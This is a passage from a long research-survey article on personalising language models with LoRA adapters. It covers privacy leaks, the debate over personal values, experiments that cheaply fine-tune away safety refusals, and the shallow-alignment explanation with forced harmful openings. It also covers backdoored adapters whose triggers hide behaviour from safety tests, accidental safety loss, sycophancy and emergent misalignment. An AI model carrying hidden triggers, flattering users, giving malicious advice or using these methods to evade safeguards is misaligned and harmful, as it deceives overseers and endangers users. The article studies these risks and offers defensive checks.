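A private adapter in the same tests had 4.19 million weights. On movie tags, the model scored 47.0% without personalisation, 55.2% with retrieval, 61.9% with a private adapter and 64.5% with LINEUP. Removing the eight personal numbers lowered LINEUP's score by only about one point, to 63.4%. With a single record from each user, LINEUP sorted 80.6% of news items correctly, compared with 79.3% for private adapters and 78.3% for the unpersonalised model. Sui and colleagues were testing their own method, but the averages over three runs are consistent across six tasks. A home user couldn't build the shared bank because it requires records from many people.

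Other researchers do away with training for each user. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. *PRISP* (2026) explains how Text-to-LoRA, published by Charakorn and colleagues in 2025, uses one to turn a written task description $t$ into the two LoRA matrices for every layer $l$:

$$\{(A_l, B_l)\} = H(t)$$

Most of the computation goes into training $H$ beforehand. After that, a user can write a new description and get a new adapter at once. Later hypernetworks accept whole documents, and *vSFT* (2026) uses one to let a program revise its own adapter after written feedback. Some of the claims about personal use go beyond what was tested. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, promise "user-specific" adapters, but their experiments match pictures with captions and involve no individual's writing.

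The 2025 paper on instant adaptation describes Profile-to-PEFT, a hypernetwork that generates an adapter for each person from a summary of their history and a few relevant records. To train it, the researchers attached each generated adapter to the frozen model, measured the loss on that person's later records, and used the loss to adjust the hypernetwork. On classification tasks, the generated adapters averaged 58.0%, compared with 57.5% for the person's full history in the prompt, 56.8% for private adapters, and 56.5% for a written profile in the prompt. These differences are small, and the larger benefit was speed. An answer took 40 milliseconds with a generated adapter and 462 milliseconds with the full history.

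When Sui and colleagues retested Profile-to-PEFT, private adapters beat it on five of six tasks, scoring 61.9% to its 52.1% on movie tags. In the earlier paper, Profile-to-PEFT's generated adapters had won on movie tags, 44.2% to 39.1%. The choice of users may explain the reversal, since the earlier paper sampled users at random and the retest used people with unusually long histories, who gain the most from private training. The two papers also used different base models.

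Google's researchers had better results on longer texts. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for models of 1 and 2 billion weights, small enough for a phone. In almost every set-up using product reviews and Reddit posts, more than three quarters of users got a higher ROUGE score with a generated adapter than with an adapter shared by everyone. All the methods did poorly on paper titles.

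One of their results casts doubt on the scoring. Models that had the person's examples in the prompt were best at predicting the words the person actually wrote, but their generated texts had the lowest ROUGE scores. Since two reasonable measures of writing like someone can disagree this much, a small difference on either is weak evidence of whether the person would prefer the result. The bakery's owner should trust her own reading of the replies over a count of shared words.

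### What a personal adapter can reveal

An adapter trained on someone's emails may reveal information about that person. Even a small adapter is large enough to hold 400 of the owner's replies word for word, though it doesn't necessarily store them.

One of the two main tests for leaks is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assembles fifteen such attacks on LoRA-tuned models, some of which use the original model as a reference. The reported AUC was 0.775 under cautious training settings. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, an attack with that score rates the training text as the likelier member about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A LoRA file can therefore leak information despite its small size, though this level of accuracy is far from proof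 that any single email was in the training data.

A data extraction attack tries to make a model reproduce its training texts. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested an existing extraction attack on three models tuned with two datasets. Models tuned with parameter-efficient methods leaked less than those tuned with standard fine-tuning, although some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation.

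The risk for a personal adapter could be higher than these averages, because training passes over the same few hundred texts several times and everyone knows whose texts they are. An adapter that stays on the shop computer is no riskier than the emails stored there. The danger comes from uploading it, and merging it into the base model first doesn't remove what it has memorised. LINEUP's eight numbers take up only 16 bytes, so they could hardly contain an email, but the shared bank might still reveal something about the people whose records it was trained on.

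### The argument over personalised values

People disagree about whether a model should adopt its user's opinions and moral judgements, and about who should set the limits. Few would object to a model that copies a baker's tone.

Supporters of tuning models to personal values point out that every model already reflects somebody's choices. A company decides what its model refuses and how it discusses religion, and it can change those decisions without asking users. Tan, Zeng and colleagues also argue that people who own their adapter can shape the model more deeply and needn't give their history to a provider. This should matter most to people whose views or customs are poorly represented in the company's training.

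Private adapters seem a weak way to serve speakers of minority languages, though language is often part of the case for them. Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to be enough for a language the model had never seen, and one person's emails would be far too little text. Speakers of a minority language would do better to pool their writing and train a shared model.

The evidence on unusual individuals is mixed. Augenstein and colleagues concede that a generated adapter would serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, because the hypernetwork can only draw on the people in its training data. They expect such a person to benefit only from private fine-tuning. Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested users chosen for being unlike those in the training data, and their results don't support that expectation. When sorting news into categories, the untuned model scored 57.9%, private adapters 55.8% and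 generated adapters 62.4%. Putting the person's full history in the prompt worked best, at 65.5%. Training the hypernetwork on more varied users helped much more than just adding users. But these results are weak evidence about values, because sorting news differently from other people is very different from holding a minority view.

Critics worry about flattery, dependence and prejudice. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that a model can become too flattering without anyone intending it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how personal context affects models. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context, and stored memory profiles produced the largest increases. The researchers put the context in the prompt and did not train any adapters. An adapter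 trained on answers that someone liked could plausibly have the same effect, and it would be harder to switch off than a memory profile.

Personal adapters could reinforce prejudice because the benchmarks reward a model for repeating what the person did before. If someone always rates books by women a star lower, a model that learns to do the same gets a better score. Tan, Zeng and colleagues and Sui and colleagues both warn that biased histories can produce biased answers, but neither reports an experiment showing it. Their tests also can't detect whether people become dependent on a personal model, because they use old records and don't follow people who use one for months.

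*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, lists benefits and risks for individuals and society and proposes a compromise. Some limits would apply to everyone, and no user could remove them. The organisation providing the model could add its own rules, and users could adjust the model as they liked within those bounds.

This arrangement seems sensible for a hosted service, where a company can enforce the outer limits. On a home computer, the person who trains the adapter also controls the weights that produce the model's refusals. That person could keep the limits, remove them deliberately, or weaken them by accident while teaching the model something harmless.

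## Experiments in which safety training is removed on purpose

People who train adapters at home can also train a model to stop refusing requests. In 2023, two teams tested how difficult and expensive this was on the best open-weight models of the time.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained LoRA adapters for compressed versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used one GPU and spent less than 200 dollars, including the cost of producing the training examples. They then tested the original and tuned versions of the largest model on 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The original refused 744 (95%) and the tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the tuned model scored 63% and the original 62%.

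The change also spread to copyright, which the training had left out. The tuned model refused only about 12 of 103 requests that involved it. The original models weren't especially hard to get past either. On another set of requests, a simple prompting trick cut their refusal rate to between 35% and 55%, and fine-tuning removed nearly all the remaining refusals.

At the precision the researchers used, the largest model needs 70 to 80 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card has, though the 7-billion-weight version would fit on one. The result supports the expectation that a low-rank change can remove refusals. It doesn't show how low the rank can be, because Lermen and colleagues kept their exact method, training data and altered weights private.

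Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, independently reached much the same result. They used full fine-tuning on eight models from five organisations, each with at most 13 billion weights, and reported needing about one hour on one data-centre GPU. Their 200 test questions came from three categories absent from the training data. The models gave harmful answers to 0–25.5% of the questions before fine-tuning and 98–99.5% afterwards. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks fell by at most one point, and some rose.

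The training examples were all in English, but the altered Llama model also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original had complied with just under 20% in each language. The training had apparently weakened the model's general tendency to refuse, rather than teaching it which particular questions to answer.

### Newer and larger models

Developers have since released several generations of open-weight models and changed their safety training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on related multiple-choice questions hardly changed,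 and ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five with extra protection against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of alteration, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, and searched for the most damaging version of each. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing it was.

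They also rejected any altered model whose score on a harder version of MMLU had fallen by more than a tenth, so a model that had scored 40% had to keep at least 36%. Even so, each of the 21 models had at least one alteration that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. These are the worst cases from 40 trials of each alteration on each model, and a hobbyist who tried only once might do less damage. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though additional tests went up to 70 billion. That range covers the sizes people can tune at home, but not the largest open-weight models.

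### Why a little training is enough

The finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly alters an answer's first few tokens suggests a reason. A model writes one token at a time, so that

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful remainder} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose the two probabilities on the right are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.72. If safety training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. But the model can still produce the rest of the answer, so anything that restores the opening brings back nearly all the harm.

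The researchers tested this by fixing the first words of the answer. When they made a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training begin with a short refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a few words were enough to make it look safety-trained. When they started the safety-trained version's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens, it rose to 57.0%.

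This would explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, so the unlikely opening of a harmful answer produces a large loss and gradient, and training changes it first. In one run on the safety-trained model, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write sample answers don't normally begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for the later part. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal itself is weaker for later tokens.

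### How well the explanation has held up

Newer models show the same change in their opening words. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that each of five models would begin its answer with a refusal. The probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a model that has stopped refusing would stop opening with refusals under almost any theory.

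Experiments that limit changes to the opening of a response during fine-tuning give better evidence that the opening matters a great deal. In the 2024 paper, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%. When the researchers used the same examples but heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens, the figure was 4.6%.

In the same paper, the researchers also trained the model to return to refusing after a harmful start, which extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. With 40 harmful tokens already in place, the share of harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Yet the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often somewhat less than before. If shallowness were the only problem, it should have resisted much better. Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers changes the model's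 behaviour at every position in the answer, so it can presumably overwrite deep refusals as well as shallow ones.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the narrower claim about forced openings. Its training method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, on average, between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer, and the resulting models coped better when someone else had written the first words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because text that turns harmful at any point tends to stay harmful.

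Other experiments looked inside the models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even deep into a harmful answer, a model's internal activations still indicate that the text is harmful, though the model keeps writing it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled the neurons that contributed most to reasoning, which badly hurt performance on a reasoning task but barely affected performance on a safety task. This suggests that refusal depends little on the abilities that make a model useful, which would explain why those abilities survive when a model stops refusing.

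The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that safety is merely a filter added at the end. That seems about right, and it fits with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding no directions in the weights that carried only safety.

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate depends on which requests the researchers use and how they identify refusals. Lermen and colleagues searched the answers for common refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded unusually. For the tuned 70-billion-weight model, a person also read all 886 answers and added any refusals the search had missed, so the figure of 0.6% is fairly trustworthy. Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem, in that some models called a request illegal and then answered it anyway, and they also checked answers by hand.

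Most newer studies use another language model as the grader because they have too many answers for people to read. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a serious fault in this approach. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions had lost the ability to answer these requests and replied with a single letter. The automatic grader marked many of these letters as unsafe, although they contained no harmful information, so the models appeared less safe when they were only less capable.

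Even when the answers made sense, a grader that checked for compliance and one that checked for harmful content rated the same models differently. The results also depended on the test questions. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in their own harmfulness score had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other benchmarks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is enough to show that safeguards have gone when refusals fall from 95% to below 1%, but it is a poor basis for ranking two models a few points apart.

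A low refusal rate shows that a model is willing to answer, but the answers may be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately and multiplied them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} \approx \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}$$

A model that gets 85% of related test questions right scores about 0.04 if it answers 5% of dangerous requests and about 0.81 if it answers 95%. Because larger models know more, the difference in scores between the original and altered versions grew with model size.

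The formula probably overstates the danger. The knowledge questions are harmless and have four options, so a fully compliant model with no knowledge would score about 0.25 by guessing. Choosing the right option is also much easier than giving someone a complete and correct plan. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

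They also found that fine-tuning made written answers worse, which multiple-choice tests had missed. When they asked the fine-tuned models harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers, quality was typically 10 to 30 percentage points below the original's, with smaller losses in larger models. Lermen and colleagues found no loss of ability, but they relied on two multiple-choice tests, which could have missed a similar decline. Editing the weights directly, without training, left the quality of answers almost unchanged. A pilot test in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no safeguards left on open-weight models altered in that way.

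How much correctness matters depends on the request. Faulty instructions for a weapon may be useless, but a fake news story only has to be convincing. One sample answer from Lermen and colleagues is an invented newspaper article, harmful because it falsely claims that the risks of smoking may be overstated. For technical tasks, an expert would have to check whether the answers would work, and some developers now include such checks in their own worst-case tests. Lermen and colleagues considered the risk of misuse from the models of their time limited, and were more worried about what later models could do.

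### Adapters with hidden behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motivation to remove a model's safeguards. They don't need the skill if someone else has uploaded a version with the safeguards removed. But anyone who downloads a stranger's adapter has to trust that it does only what the uploader says it does.

An adapter can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In one of the 2024 experiments on the first few tokens, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to keep refusing harmful requests unless the trigger was present. It gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. The figures for a Gemma model were 2.0% and 82.3%. The original Gemma model had given harmful answers to 1.8%, so a safety test without the trigger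 would have found almost nothing wrong with the altered one.

The experiment used full models, but LoRA training can teach the same kind of behaviour, and the hidden behaviour need not involve harmful requests. An adapter sold as a polite shop assistant could recommend a certain supplier whenever a customer mentions flour. The person who shares the adapter may not know about the backdoor either, if someone else tampered with the training data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data planted triggered behaviour, regardless of the model's size.

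Further safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Dombrowski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that hidden behaviour they had planted survived such training. A follow-up the same year had more success with detection, using simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal results) to catch models of this kind. However, the researchers had built those models themselves and knew what they were looking for, unlike someone who downloads an unfamiliar adapter.

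If the bakery's owner wanted to use a stranger's customer-service adapter, she could start by checking who published it, which base model it needs, and whether the description lists its training data. A separate adapter is a better choice than a merged model, because she can get the base model from its original maker. She should also choose a file format that stores only numbers, since some older formats can run a program when opened.

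She could then test the base model with and without the adapter on the same emails and a few requests it should decline, and look for differences that the description doesn't explain. This would catch a crude alteration but probably miss a trigger she never types. It would be safer to have the model only draft replies, which she reads before sending, and to give it no access to her accounts. She could avoid the stranger's file by training an adapter on her own 400 emails, though she would still have to trust the base model.

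## Experiments in which fine-tuning changes values by accident

Even if the bakery's owner trains only on her own emails, she could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. She has little reason to check for this, since she isn't trying to remove them.

Much of the research on this risk builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with full fine-tuning. They then tested the models on 330 requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, meaning the model fully carried out the harmful request.

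| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The obedience examples trained the model to put following instructions first. They contained nothing harmful, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. The last three rows cover fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Alpaca is the Stanford instruction set, Dolly is a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about pictures. After a single pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with almost a third of the harmful requests.

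Before training, Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly because they touched on safety. The results therefore apply to fine-tuning on data that contain no refusals of dangerous requests, such as the bakery's emails and probably most personal collections.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. By that measure, the Alpaca-tuned Llama complied with only 5.2% of the instructions and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 20.2%. GPT-4's scores agreed well with human ratings when both only had to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, so grading error alone doesn't explain the higher figures. Both models lost more resistance to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to other kinds.

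Training settings made a large difference. Tuning Llama on Alpaca in batches of 16 instead of 128 raised the harmful share from 16.1% to 23.6%. Also multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 raised it to 46.4%. Extra passes through the data did not add to the damage, perhaps because overfitting also made the model worse at harmful tasks. Hobbyists are probably at the riskier end of this range because they have to use small batches.

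### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who selected the harmless examples whose intermediate results in the model, or whose gradients, were most like those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on these examples reduced safety.

The arithmetic of a training step shows why gradients matter here. Let $L_h$ be the loss on a set of harmful answers, $g_h$ its gradient, and $g_i$ the gradient from one harmless example. For a small, plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the harmless example,

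$$L_h(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_h(\theta)-\eta\,(g_h\cdot g_i)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and the step on the harmless example also lowers the loss on harmful answers, making them more likely. Cheerful instructions for baking bread could have this effect if they push the model towards the same sort of opening as instructions for something dangerous.

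*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including shallow safety training and models' tendency to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, since pretraining involved far more data than safety training did. It also notes that toxicity filters can't catch these examples, because the text isn't toxic. None of these studies used anything like the bakery's emails, but a set of replies that all begin with "Of course!" seems more likely to cause trouble than one that includes some polite refusals.

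### Newer models

The loss still appears in more recent models, though less consistently. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, which develops a patch for tuned models, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested versions of small Llama and Qwen models published by others. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's own instruction-tuned model. But one of the eight was the original pretrained model, which had never been instruction-tuned, and another had had its refusals deliberately removed.

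Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points, mostly because one model lost 14.2. Four of the other five lost between 1 and 6 points, and the fifth gained 6. The makers of some of these models may also have used harmful training data. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B did not become less safe on average, though they refused harmless requests more often.

Ordinary training can even increase refusals. In one experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When harmful questions and answers made up 5% of the training data, attacks on the tuned models succeeded 94–96% of the time. In a set of 400 examples, 5% is only 20. A few harmful entries in a large downloaded conversation dataset are therefore a bigger concern than the harmless majority.

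### Whether LoRA protects refusals

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that LoRA preserved refusals less well than full fine-tuning in vision-language models, even though it usually forgets less. These models accept pictures as well as text, and developers often build them by tuning a safety-trained text model on questions about images. The researchers compared full and LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5, trained on the same data, by giving them AdvBench's harmful requests without any pictures. They then removed examples that a classifier had marked as unsafe from the data and trained the models again.

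| Harmful requests not refused | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text model before tuning | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| LoRA | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The classifier had flagged 247 examples. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, and so picked up more from the unsafe ones. Cleaning the data nearly closed the gap on this test, which supports their explanation. On a second test of 200 unsafe questions, however, the larger LoRA model still answered 10.5% after cleaning, compared with 6.5% for its fully tuned counterpart. The evidence is suggestive at best, because these gaps amount to between 8 and about 20 answers and the researchers report no repeated runs.

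Qi and colleagues also got a worse result from LoRA than from full fine-tuning when they trained on harmless data. After training on Alpaca, Llama fully complied with 25.2% of harmful requests under LoRA and 16.1% under full fine-tuning. But the LoRA run used a batch size of 16, while the full fine-tuning run used 128. Full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, so batch size accounts for most of the difference. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rates were almost identical, at 80.6% and 80.0%.

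By contrast, *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate images, found that LoRA training on harmless pictures and captions generally damaged safety less than full fine-tuning did, and that higher ranks did more damage than lower ones. It attributes this to a small, confined update being unlikely to overwrite whatever makes the model safe. That may be true of image models, but a small change is enough to remove a language model's refusals.

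These disagreements have at least three sources. LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high rates. Some datasets that look harmless contain a few harmful examples. Researchers also measured safety differently, by refusal phrases, by a grader's scores, or by what appeared in a picture. A fair comparison would train both methods to equal skill on the new task and then count refusals over several runs. Until someone does this on a range of models, it is unsafe to assume that LoRA keeps refusals intact.

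### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any mention of the security holes. Some of the models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves, recommending violence as a way to make quick money, and calling for the eradication of humanity.

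Betley and colleagues tested for it with eight open-ended questions, each asked many times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the original experiments found misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6%.

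*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. Fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, is therefore not enough to cause it. The harm seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the original data gives users dangerous code without warning them.

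Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong change in their refusals. A model can therefore pass a refusal test and still give vicious advice to someone who says they are bored.

### Smaller models and a rank-1 adapter

Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues made emergent misalignment easier to study by producing it in several smaller open models. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports instead of insecure code. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

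Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, and Rao and colleagues repeated this on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. With the scaling that Rao and colleagues used, the adapter changes a layer's output by

$$256\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The bracket is a single number, so for any input the adapter can only add a multiple of the same vector $b$. On one of this model's 5,120 by 13,824 feed-forward matrices, it has 18,944 trained numbers, or about one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

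An adapter this simple could hardly teach a model a whole set of harmful attitudes. More likely, the model had already learned from pretraining text how a malicious character talks, and the adapter makes it talk that way more often. A low-rank change can still be strong. The factor of 256 is far larger than the 2 that the usual rule gives for the same researchers' rank-32 adapters. The experiment shows that a strong change in one direction can be enough, but not whether ordinary training works the same way.

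Drake and Eberstadt tested how rank affects the result by training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. The share of misaligned answers fell as rank rose:

| Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

The proposed explanation is that an adapter with little capacity can't learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code precisely, so it lowers the loss by making the whole model more malicious. A method with more capacity can learn just the habit. Full fine-tuning again stayed near zero in four repeated runs.

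This does not make LoRA more dangerous than full fine-tuning in general. In the same researchers' experiments, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good medical advice. Training on insecure code had little effect on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights at any LoRA rank. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 7-billion-weight model give misaligned answers about 24% of the time, so models small enough for home hardware can also be affected.

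### Personas inside the model

Several teams have looked for the malicious character inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's intermediate results into features that researchers can examine one at a time. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

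Researchers can test whether a feature causes behaviour by adding it to the model's intermediate results, or removing it, while the model writes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

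Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of bad data affect the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three LoRA versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, each trained on different data. It ranked each version's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three of the top five were the same in every version.

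A rival explanation is that fine-tuning merely weakens safety training and lets older behaviour return. Drake and Eberstadt tested both explanations by measuring how far each tuned model had moved back towards its state before safety training, and how far it had moved towards the malicious persona. Models trained on secure code had moved back about as far as those trained on insecure code. But only the LoRA models trained on insecure code had moved towards the persona, and only they were clearly misaligned. This is good evidence that weakened safety training alone does not explain the misalignment, at least in this family of models.

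The persona account also has problems. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a misaligned model, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%, which leaves about half the effect unexplained. When they pushed a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a persona switch. They used the original model's intermediate results to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data, and found that closer prompts drew more malicious answers after tuning. The average correlation between distance and malicious answers was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. The direction linked to bad medical advice was also almost unrelated to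 the one linked to insecure code, and removing the insecure-code direction from a medically misaligned model made it worse.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise used a model's intermediate results before tuning to predict how it would score on individual questions afterwards. Together, these experiments suggest that models contain several related directions that can produce malicious answers, and that the training data determine which of them become stronger and which questions bring them out. Calling this a "persona" is convenient but makes the change sound more complete than it is.

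### Doubts about the evidence

Sceptics point out that the rates are often low and depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A rate of 5% comes from a small set of questions chosen because they allow for misbehaviour. Some of the answers counted as misbehaviour may not be emergent. If a model trained on risky financial advice recommends a reckless investment to someone who wants to make money quickly, it has only repeated its training. The judges are also imperfect. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores.

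The form of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, and that further bad advice no longer affected it. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

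*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports experiments that trained models on harmless but unusual tastes. After training on odd aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) did. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had produced a rate of 4.0%. Either training on harmless oddities can misalign a model, or the usual test wrongly counts some odd answers as misaligned.

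Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark to answer such doubts. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and, for 12 of the datasets, also trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers. They replaced the handful of open questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, left out items related to the training subject, and measured ability and coherence separately. The matching models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the effect. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

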